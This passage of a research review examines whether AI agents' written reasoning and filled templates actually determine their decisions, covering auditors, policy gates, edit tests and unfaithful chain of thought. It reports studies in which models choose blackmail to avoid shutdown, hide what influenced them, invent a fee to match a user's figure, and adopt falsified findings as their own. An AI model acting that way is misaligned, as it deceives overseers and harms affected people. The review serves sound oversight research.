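*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a system that uses a language model to audit reasoning. SAVER has a model write four lines of reasoning in different styles and selects two. An auditor checks these for six faults: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations. For each fault, it identifies the step and specifies what would count as a repair. The model edits only that step, and the cycle repeats up to ten times before the agent commits to an answer.

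This can improve a record. In one example, an agent that had to give an arena's seating capacity estimated 3,700 without a source. The auditor flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved document. A program with a fixed vocabulary might have been unable to recognize the first answer as a guess.

Yuan and colleagues present SAVER as a method for agents, but they tested it on question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.98 detected faults per answer with chain of thought and 0.37 with SAVER. The share of correct answers rose from 38.3% to 43.7%. Without SAVER's repair step, the model averaged 1.56 detected faults and answered 44.0% of questions correctly. Repair therefore removed about three-quarters of the detected faults without making the answers more accurate.

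One possible reason is that many of the faults were harmless. Another is that the same auditing procedure guided the repairs and produced the final fault counts, so the counts could fall even if the reasoning became no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit relies on the underlying model, whose biases may affect the result.

An auditor that shares the agent's weaknesses can repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose a shop's order record gives a purchase date of 4 March as "04/03", and the agent reads this as 3 April. When the customer makes a request on 10 April, the purchase looks one week old but is really 37 days old. If the same model audits this entry, it may well open the record and read 3 April again, whereas a program written for the database's date format would read 4 March.

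Experiments support this concern. In *Verification Mirage*, a 2026 study of medical image questions, six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer. Using a different model to check the answers helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.

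The overlap may be smaller when models review agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made as judges, and found an average overlap of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A judge from another developer is therefore probably worth using, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the order record.

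### The four faulty refunds

None of these systems was built for the kettle case, but their rules suggest how they would handle it. The last column of the table adds a check on the payment itself.

| Error | Logic check on the agent's claims | Citation check | Audit by the same model | Rule applied before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | Misses it | Misses it if the cited record exists | Catches it if the auditor reads the date correctly | Blocks payment |
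| Invalid step | Catches it | Misses it | Probably catches it | Blocks payment |
| Action mismatch | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because the audit comes before the action | Blocks payment |
| Unrecorded cause | Rejects the goodwill exception, misses the anger | Misses both if the agent cites a policy line | May reject the exception, misses the anger | Blocks payment, misses the anger |

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a check of the kind in the last column. The software turns a written policy into rules and tests each tool call against them before the call runs. It uses facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never the model's own claims. In simulated airline service, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

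Such a gate would stop all four late refunds without using the template, but the false date would stay in the record and could mislead a later reviewer. A shop that wants both the payment and the explanation to be correct therefore needs to check each of them.

The gate also depends on the quality of its rules, which a language model drafted. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the airline drafts, and their software repaired or rejected those drafts. One draft required the agent to verify the customer's identity before using any tool, including the tools for verifying identity. In a banking test, a rule that passed these checks blocked a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

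### Claims too broad to check

Suppose the shop allows late refunds for customers who pose a "low risk" of abusing the policy. A program can confirm that a customer has had one refund in the past year. It can't confirm that the risk is low unless the shop defines the term, for example as fewer than three refunds a year. Even then, someone still has to judge whether the definition picks out the right customers. Without a definition, an agent can fill its record with minor facts that all pass the program's checks and still decide the case on a judgment that no program has tested.

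In open-ended work, much of the value of checking may come from assessing interpretive claims. When Sanayei and colleagues turned off the model call that assesses these claims, Sauron's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.93. Sending exact claims to that model instead of comparing them mechanically made no difference, partly because exact claims were rare in the test. Sauron disagreed with human reviewers on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than about the evidence.

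Narrow checks also fail to confirm many claims that are true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a strict program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to their sources, and it certified only about a third of the claims that could be traced. Other checkers reject valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes an agent-written checker that failed a permitted database query because the agent had left the query tool off its list. A reviewer's screen should therefore show "not confirmed" separately from "false". *Beyond fabrication* recommends letting the program certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for people to review.

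## Testing whether the written steps determine the decision

A record can pass every check described so far without having influenced the decision. If the refund agent decided to refuse and only then counted the 39 days, it would leave the same record as an agent that counted first. Checking that the fields agree with the decision can't distinguish these agents, because the model could have produced both the fields and the decision from the case itself.

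The edit test suggested earlier, changing "39 days" to "29 days" and seeing whether the agent pays, can help separate them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on rubrics, checklists and other fixed structures that closely resemble reasoning templates. The models they tested answered single questions and took no actions.

### One edited rubric entry

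The test has four parts:

- *X* is the input, such as a student's answer to a chemistry question.
- *M* is the structure the model writes, such as a rubric with each entry marked true or false.
- *Y* is the decision, such as a grade.
- *C* is a fixed rule that computes *Y* from *M*. In the chemistry task, it counts the entries marked true.

The rule makes the test precise because every edit to the rubric implies exactly one grade, whereas it is often unclear how changing a sentence in ordinary prose should change the answer.

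In one case, a student explained why each successive electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric entries true and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues then changed the entry on how potential energy relates to ionization energy from true to false. They kept the question and the student's answer in the prompt, placed the edited rubric at the start of the model's reply, and had the model supply only the grade. It gave a 6, as the rule requires.

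In another case, the model marked four rubric entries true but gave a grade of 6. (The paper describes this rubric as supporting a 6, but the printed version has only four true entries.) When the researchers substituted the correct rubric, which had two true entries, the model gave a grade of 2.

They calculate two scores over *N* cases:

> F(before) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]
>
> F(both) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

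Here mᵢ is the structure the model wrote in case *i*, yᵢ is its decision, and the primes mark the edited structure and the decision that followed it. 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if not. The first score needs no edit, and a program can calculate it from ordinary records, much as a program found the poker agent's invalid steps. The second score counts a case only if the model also follows the edit. The silicon answer whose grade went from 7 to 6 counts toward both scores. The one that went from 6 to 2 counts toward neither, because the initial grade didn't match the model's own rubric.

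### Twelve models, four tasks

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. Besides grading chemistry, the models checked claims by answering yes-or-no sub-questions, tested statements about tables by writing a database-style query, and predicted what short programs return by listing the value of each variable line by line. These are the averages across the 12 models:

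| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code traces | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The paper reports an average gap of around 18 to 23 points between the first and last columns on three of the four tasks, and a smaller one on the task involving tables. Its averages seem to leave out the largest model, so they differ slightly from the table. The paper concludes that the structures influence the models' decisions but don't reliably determine them.

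The gap alone is weak evidence that a model ignores its written fields, because unreliability also produces a gap. A model that always uses its rubric but adds it up correctly only 70% of the time would, if its mistakes are independent, be consistent before the edit in 70% of cases and both before and after it in 49%. That is a gap of 21 points, even though the model ignores no fields. A small gap can also be misleading. Llama-3.2 3B had no gap on tables because it was never consistent, even before the edit.

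Comparing the first two columns is more informative. In chemistry grading, the largest models followed the edited rubric about as reliably as their own. Qwen-3 32B scored 85% with its own rubric and 86% with the edited one, Llama-3.1 70B scored 70% and 77%, and Qwen3-235B scored 83% on each. But on code traces, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, with the edited trace in only 17%, and with both in 16%.

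In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and a final answer of 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7 in the code trace. A model that relies on the edited trace should then answer 14, while one that ignores it and works from the function will still answer 8.

In fact-checking, the models could also reach a verdict without following their written steps. They judged 82% of claims correctly on average without a checklist, but only about 60% with one. Because the checklist lowered accuracy and didn't fully determine the verdict, it wasn't worth using, at least for these models.

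### Errors and corrections

Somov and colleagues introduced errors into the correct structures that models had written and replaced the incorrect ones with correct versions. Models generally followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections, especially on chemistry and tables. The two rates were closer on fact-checking.

This result is discouraging for a reviewer who hopes to change an agent's decision by correcting a field. But the two kinds of edit involved different cases. Corrections applied only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases may be harder. A fairer comparison would make both kinds of edit to the same cases, for instance by introducing an error into a correct structure and later reversing it.

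The results may also not carry over to the models that companies now use. The researchers tested no closed models, because the method requires control over the text presented as the model's own output. They also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. A model that reasons between the edited fields and the decision might follow the edit more closely, or it might be more likely to detect the conflict and reject the edit.

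### Telling or training a model to follow its fields

The standard prompt didn't say that the structure might have been edited, so when a rubric conflicted with the student's answer, a model could reasonably rely on the answer. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. One said that the structure might have been changed and should take priority in a conflict, and the other called the structure the ultimate truth.

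The effect varied by model and task. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 8B's score for consistency both times rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B's score fell on grading and rose on fact-checking. Some larger models improved on fact-checking, with Qwen-3 32B rising from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. But Qwen3-235B fell to 0.01, and its accuracy fell to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read the format of most of the model's replies.

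The researchers also trained two models on pairs of replies, marking the reply that followed the edited structure as better than the one that kept the original decision. This raised Qwen-3 8B's grading score from 0.52 to 0.73. Both models improved on code traces, though Llama-3.1 8B's results varied widely between training runs.

On fact-checking, the same training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its consistency with the checklist before the edit from 0.72 to 0.93. Its consistency both before and after the edit went from 0.31 to 0.29. Checking only whether its verdicts matched the unedited checklists would have shown a large improvement, even though the model had become no better at following an edited checklist.

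Following the template fields more closely isn't always better. An agent that follows them regardless of the input will also follow a false entry, such as a misread purchase date.

### Letting a tool compute the decision

A developer can also have a tool, rather than the model, compute the final decision. Somov and colleagues turned the rule *C* into such a tool. In the grading task, the model fills in the rubric, passes the list of true and false values to the tool, and receives the grade. If someone edits those values, the model only has to pass on the edited list for the grade to reflect the edit.

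In tests with eight models, using the tool nearly closed the gap, leaving less than 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions included two small models on grading, Gemma-2 2B with a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B with 18, which seem to have had trouble copying the rubric into a valid tool call. The size of the improvement on fact-checking is less certain than the remaining gap, because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's gap without the tool as 63 points in this experiment and 41 in its main results.

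The improvement has two possible explanations. The models may have been using their fields but failing to apply the rule, in which case the tool helped by doing the calculation. Or they may have been bypassing the fields and deciding from the input, in which case the tool helped by preventing this. Because the tool does both, the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. Removing the input and leaving the calculation to the model would distinguish them better, but the researchers kept the input in place throughout.

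The paper's conclusion describes the gap as largely computational, but its discussion of code traces attributes the failure to active bypass. I think the explanation differs by task. In grading, the larger models follow edited rubrics as well as their own, and the smaller models' failures seem to come from difficulty with counting and formatting. On code traces, difficulty with the rule doesn't explain Qwen3-235B's results well, because it was the most consistent of the 12 models with its own traces but one of the least consistent with edited ones. A model that can predict a function's output by reading the code has little need for a trace. Model size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since Llama-3.1 70B followed edited code traces more often than any other model, in 47% of cases.

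Average accuracy fell when a tool tied the decision to the fields, from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, and from 40% to 30% on code. It hardly changed on grading. Some of the loss may come from malformed tool calls. But the tool also applies the rule to whatever the model wrote, so a model that used to write a faulty trace and still give the right answer will now give a wrong one. This has some value for an auditor, who can at least see the error in the fields, but it is worse for a customer whose refund depends on the answer.

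### When a model ignores an edit

A model can use its written steps and still give an answer that doesn't reflect an edit to them. In the code example, the edited trace shows 7, but the function still produces 4. The model might read the trace, detect the contradiction and correct it.

Reasoning models often correct errors in their written reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted wrong steps and invented facts in the reasoning of nine open models, using problems that all nine could solve. The models usually still reached the right answer, and phrases of doubt such as "wait" played a large part in their recovery. An auditor can see such a correction in the text. In the tests by Somov and colleagues, the models could write only the final decision after the edited structure, so an auditor could not tell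 from the text whether a model had corrected the structure or ignored it.

The wording of the edit matters too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote some by hand and got others by sampling the model repeatedly at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, while the model's own sentences sometimes eliminated it. Handwritten edits can therefore make written steps look less influential than they are.

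In the same study, Macar and colleagues tested whether a reason the models gave for blackmail had driven the decision. Some models wrote that their survival took precedence over ethics. The researchers removed such sentences and resampled the rest of the reasoning, discarding versions in which the idea came back. This hardly changed the choice between blackmail and other responses, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. An auditor who relied on the remarks about survival to explain the decision would have misidentified what led to it.

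Templates complicate the test further because their fields overlap. If a tester changes "39 days" to "29 days" in the assessment but leaves both dates in the observation, the model can count the days again. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) accounts for this redundancy by measuring a step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered. In the kettle example, a tester would edit the assessment alone, then edit the dates as well, and compare the decisions.

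### An edit test on an agent

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran edit tests on a simple agent that reasoned in free text. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at various points and made it choose a move immediately.

In the first test, the agent received reasoning it had written in a different situation, where it had chosen a different move. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and only 13% to 17% to the move it had made in the current situation. The second test added a single sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent switched every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that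 probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

So written text can strongly steer an agent's next action. But the added sentence named the move to make, which is more like editing the decision field than the observation, so the result doesn't show that the agent relies on the facts it records. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the agent chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall blocked the way.

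Agents that use tools are harder to test because editing one step can change every later call and result. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes everything after it, and looks for replacements that make the run succeed. For the refund agent, this would require a copy of the shop's systems in which a trial payment moves no money.

### Easy and hard tasks

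The results on code suggest that models rely less on written steps when they can solve the problem without them. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this idea on free-form reasoning in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They counted the error as carried through if the model then reached a wrong answer. A right answer meant the model had either ignored the error or corrected it.

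| Task | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy on the original problems fell from 86.5% on GSM8K to 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the share of errors it carried through rose. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma carried through 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in questions about global facts. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model, carried through far fewer errors, and its rate didn't rise steadily.

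The corruptions differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared changes of the same kind. When they changed numbers, Gemma carried through 3.9% of the errors on GSM8K and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from the hard set. The rate was below 20% on two other tasks from that set, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects. The high rate on arithmetic therefore seems specific to problems where the model needs the exact number they changed.

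The absolute figures for hard tasks are probably too high. Two people reviewed a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found errors carried through in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. The tasks stayed in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model relied on the corrupted step, since any disruption might make it fail a problem it could barely solve. But the continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted text than those that ignored it, which supports the idea that the models were following the error.

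If the pattern holds for templates, a strong model may not need its fields in the kettle case, because comparing two dates is easy for it. A mistake in the assessment might then have no effect on the refund, and a flawless assessment would be weak evidence of why the agent refused. With a complicated insurance claim, the agent would be more likely to depend on what it had written, so an error in an early field could make the decision wrong.

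Jia and Mu see this as a problem for oversight because, on hard tasks, the model may follow the error before any monitor can intervene. The problem is smaller when the agent's software can pause between fields, since a program or reviewer can then check each field before the agent writes the next.

### Steps that a program executes

If software carries out the written steps to produce the answer, no test is needed to show that they determined it. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph of numbers and operations. If a problem asks for the total sold when someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, the graph contains 48 and 2, a division that gives 24, and an addition that gives 72. A program runs the graph and returns the last value as the answer.

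The models learned the format from examples and were then trained with rewards for valid graphs and correct results. Running the graphs gave better average accuracy than the other training methods on four of five benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored only 19%, against 61% for models trained to reason freely. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the free-form models benefited from earlier training on many of these problems, but some of the problems may also be hard to express as a graph.

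The models also had to state an answer after the graph, which made it possible to run the edit test from *Breaking the Chain*. On MATH, the share of cases that were consistent both before and after an edit was 21.4% with training on examples alone and 40.2% with reward training. Some improvement is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded answers that matched the graph. The models still failed the test in most cases, which is a good reason to use the program's result rather than the model's statement of it.

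On another benchmark, the score was zero for every trained model. Senatorov and colleagues redefined the arithmetic symbols in familiar GSM8K problems, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". When the program ran Qwen3-4B's graphs, they gave the correct new answer 44.3% of the time. The model's stated answers were correct 0.2% of the time and matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. The researchers infer that the model wrote a valid graph and then recalled a memorized answer.

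That may be right, but the graph also gives the original answer under ordinary arithmetic. The model could have followed its graph but used the ordinary meaning of "+" instead of the new one. Comparing its answers after an edit with the edited graph's value under ordinary arithmetic would help show which happened. In either case, only the program applied the new definitions.

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the logistics company SF Express that audits disputes over who is liable for damaged parcels. The team worked out rules from experts' past decisions and turned them into 1,193 lines of Python. On 993 cases, the program agreed with the human auditors 79.6% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt agreed 69.8% of the time.

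The comparison between code and prompts is confounded because the team had also improved the program during 22 days of use, partly on those same cases. The scores are also less impressive given that approving every appeal would have scored 74.6% on this set. On 1,462 newer cases, the program scored 77.3%, only slightly above the 76.6% from approving every appeal. On a separate set of 139 cases, it scored 74.1%, while a model working without the rules scored 82.7%. Zha and colleagues acknowledge both the confounded comparison and the program's lower score on the separate set.

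A program that computes the decision can still get it wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for controlling agents' tool calls, warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can cause such errors. The model can also make a mistake in any field it fills in. If the refund template asks whether a goodwill exception applies, a furious message could lead the model to write "yes", and the program would then pay the refund.

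## Influences that the written steps leave out

An edit test can show that a "yes" in the goodwill field caused a refund, but not that a furious message caused the "yes". This is why critics say templates conceal errors. A model can enter a plausible reason in a required "reason" field whether or not it affected the decision, and a reviewer who sees a completed form may stop looking.

The worry goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Turpin, Michael and colleagues published in 2023. They added features to prompts that favored a particular answer, such as a suggestion that it was correct. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the features, as Mehta (2026) recounts in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*

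### One debt ratio, two decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in decisions much like the refund case. Seven models screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, reasoning in free text. A language model proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or writing style. For each factor, it wrote two versions of each case, meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would and the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

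In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one with the explanation that the debt was too high relative to income, and approved the other with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion, but over 2,500 applications the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often.

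A template might not expose this. The observation field could state the correct debt ratio and even mention the applicant's religion without giving it as a reason. A lending policy might well allow both assessments, so a program that checked the fields against each other and against the application would pass both forms. The problem shows only when someone compares the two forms, and a bank normally has just one.

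Even a pair of forms can't show why an individual decision changed, because a model's decisions also vary by chance. The effect and *p*-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favor of the minority-religion applicant and 130 against. Many of those changes were probably random. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. This figure makes the omission look somewhat worse than it was, because in the random changes religion had no influence for the model to disclose.

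The effects across the three tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored minority applicants. Some unmentioned factors may be legitimate grounds for a decision, and the rewritten cases may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study's method generally counts such a dismissal as disclosure, although it shows a reviewer only that the model registered the fact, not whether the fact affected its decision.

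### Reasons that carry a hidden influence

Written steps can still be useful when they leave out an influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and gives an example that suggests how. Asked whether one can transport a coin along a sea of mercury, a model wrote that mercury's "high viscosity" would resist the coin, and answered no. When the prompt included a hint attributed to a professor, the model didn't mention the professor, but it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and that the flow would carry the coin along, and answered yes.

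The hint may have changed the steps, which may then have produced the answer. If so, the trace includes the steps but omits the hint's effect on them. In the refund case, anger might make a goodwill exception seem reasonable, and the exception might then lead to the payment. The exception would be a real reason for the payment, but not the whole reason.

Agents can similarly lose track of where an idea came from. *XYEval* (2026), which gave coding agents misleading advice, found that they sometimes presented a user's wrong suggestion as their own hypothesis.

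### A scan described in two ways

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, controlled when the influence arrived, so they could compare what an agent wrote before and after it. They used 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images and four Claude models. The audit had two phases:

1. The agent saw the image and the question. It submitted an answer, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale.
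2. The researchers kept that answer in place, introduced one false finding, and had the agent answer again with a new rationale.

The false finding was the opposite of the true one, and the agent received it either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The answer form did not include a question about whether the agent had noticed a conflict, because that might have prompted it to look for one. Roy and colleagues counted only the cases the agent had answered correctly in the first phase.

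| Model | Correct at first | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed to the wrong answer after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The agents always saw the radiologist's sentence, but Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases and never saw the false finding in the other seven. The gap between the last two columns therefore doesn't show that the agents trusted people more than tools.

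The rationales matter more to an auditor. Another language model reviewed the rationales from cases where an agent had adopted the false claim, grouped by model and by how the claim had arrived. In ten of the eleven groups, no rationale flagged the conflict. In the remaining group, two of 13 rationales did. Between 67% and 100% of the rationales in each group cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer. In 40% of the cases where Haiku adopted the tool's finding, its rationale didn't mention the tool.

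One of Opus's reversals concerned the diaphragm, which flattens when the lungs are overinflated. In the first phase, Opus wrote that both halves of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape, with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After reading the radiologist's claim, it agreed and reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". Its rationale mentions the radiologist only as someone who shares this reading, which Opus presents as its own.

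The second rationale is also false, so a person who looked at the image could catch the error. The loan explanations contain no such error. Unrecorded causes are therefore easier to find when they lead a model to misstate a fact than when they only influence a judgment.

Roy and colleagues also tested an instruction telling the agents to verify automated findings against the image. With it, Haiku deferred to the tool in nine cases instead of 15, but across the models, the remaining wrong rationales all cited the image and none flagged the conflict. The instruction may have prevented some errors while making the rest look better supported.

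The study is a pilot. Its plan called for 251 cases, and two of the eleven groups contained only one rationale each, so "0%" means very little for those groups. Nobody checked the judge's labels by hand, and all the models came from one company. A one-sentence rationale leaves little room to explain a change of mind, but the study had no condition with longer, free-form reasoning, so it can't show that the required rationale caused the omission.

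### Well-formed traces with biased conclusions

Some hidden influences leave a contradiction that a reviewer can find. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) used a language model as an auditor that wasn't given the right answer and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. In one arithmetic problem, Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 to match a user's hint. After the auditor pointed out the contradiction, the model changed its answer back to 45.

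A model can also resolve the contradiction by inventing a fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a house purchase, including fees, came to $9,500 over budget. The auditor then politely asked whether the user's figure of $11,403 meant that the model had missed a setup fee. The problem mentioned no such fee, but the model added one and changed its answer to $11,403. In a template with one line for each fee, an invented fee of $1,903 would make the total add up, so only a check against the original problem would expose it. The auditor had suggested the invented fee, so reviewers should avoid suggesting explanations in their questions.

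Chang and Geng also tested five models, all now old, on questions about cause and effect. The strictest version of their audit named the type of mistake and required the model to draw a diagram of the variables before concluding, much as a template might. In 51 cases, no version of the audit helped any model recover. Chang and Geng describe these traces as structurally valid but filled with biased conclusions. In some, the model cited historical trends to support a claim that needed experimental evidence.

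The paper's own list of cases weakens this description. Eight of the 51 are included because the model gave a verdict with no reasoning, and a few had the correct verdict but failed to name the confounder, the outside factor that made the evidence misleading. So fewer than 51 well-formed traces reached a biased conclusion. Those traces still show that a model can complete a demanding form without correcting the mistake the form was meant to prevent.

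### Asking for better reasons

A developer might ask the model to defend each field, hoping that the fields will then reflect its reasoning more faithfully. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the task of classifying 100 reviews as positive or negative. To measure how often a step was necessary, they removed one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

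With an ordinary prompt, 14.1% of the steps were necessary. Asking the model to explain why each step was needed and what would change without it raised the share only to 15.4%, although the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6. A different prompt, which asked the model to go through the key signs of sentiment one by one, raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6% but cut accuracy from 95% to 76%. The two figures for the original prompt, 14.1% and 11.9%, differ by 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.3 points gained by asking for justification.

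Basu and Chakraborty conclude that prompting can't create faithfulness, but one model and one easy task are thin evidence for such a broad claim. A single word such as "slow" can settle whether a review is negative, so removing any one sentence often doesn't change the model's answer. The type of review made more difference than the request for justification. On invented reviews with conflicting signs, such as bad acting but a beautiful story, 28% of the same model's steps were necessary, compared with 8% on reviews with a single sign.

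Requests for evidence can also produce filler. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had models fill in a field with the evidence behind their claims. The models often wrote phrases such as "checked manually" when answering difficult exam questions without tools. The field helped when the model had a test result or a passage to cite.

A template could instead include an explicit instruction to report outside influences. Mehta tested such an instruction on 11 models, using multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%.

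The instruction had serious drawbacks. In a control test without any hints, 68.2% of the replies still counted as reporting one. In another test, the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and increased how often models followed wrong hints by 23.7 points. Mehta's program detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", so a reply like "I found no hints" could count as a report. Both the 100% and the 68.2% may therefore be too high. The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the word search, and is a good reason to test a template field for reporting outside influences before using it.

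Reviewers can also question the model afterward. When Mehta asked models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of cases, but the question itself mentioned hints. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used a more open question. The researchers planted reasoning that led models to leave an item out of a list, then asked why it was missing, and the models rarely gave the planted reason. A reviewer who doesn't already suspect the cause will probably get another plausible explanation instead. Asking about a suspected cause may lead the model to confirm it, though perhaps falsely.

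### Whether templates make omission worse

Free-form reasoning has the same problem. The loan decisions, most of Mehta's trials, and Turpin and colleagues' original finding involved no template. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts read more than 1,000 free-form traces and judge whether they were faithful. The experts judged over 300 unfaithful, and selective explanation accounted for about a fifth of the signs of unfaithfulness they recorded. They saw only the text, so they would have missed any influence that left no sign in it.

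Free-form reasoning omits some causes far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Mehta's 20.7% isn't a general rate, because it includes trials in which the hint had no influence for the model to report.

The criticism of templates therefore holds only if a template makes a model omit causes more often than free-form reasoning does. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly. A good experiment would plant the same influences in the same cases and vary the instructions as *RGDT-Bench* does, from free prose to a template. It would then measure how much each influence changed the decision and how often the affected traces named it.

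The closest existing studies don't measure whether written steps leave out influences on a decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed the decisions of eight models, in JSON and in free text. The stories shifted outcomes by −0.5 points in JSON and −0.8 in free text, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring about the furious customer, but it can't show whether the written steps would disclose such an influence, because the stories had no clear effect to disclose. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) applied faithfulness measures to reasoning with and without a prescribed step format, and related them to correctness and uncertainty rather than to omitted causes.

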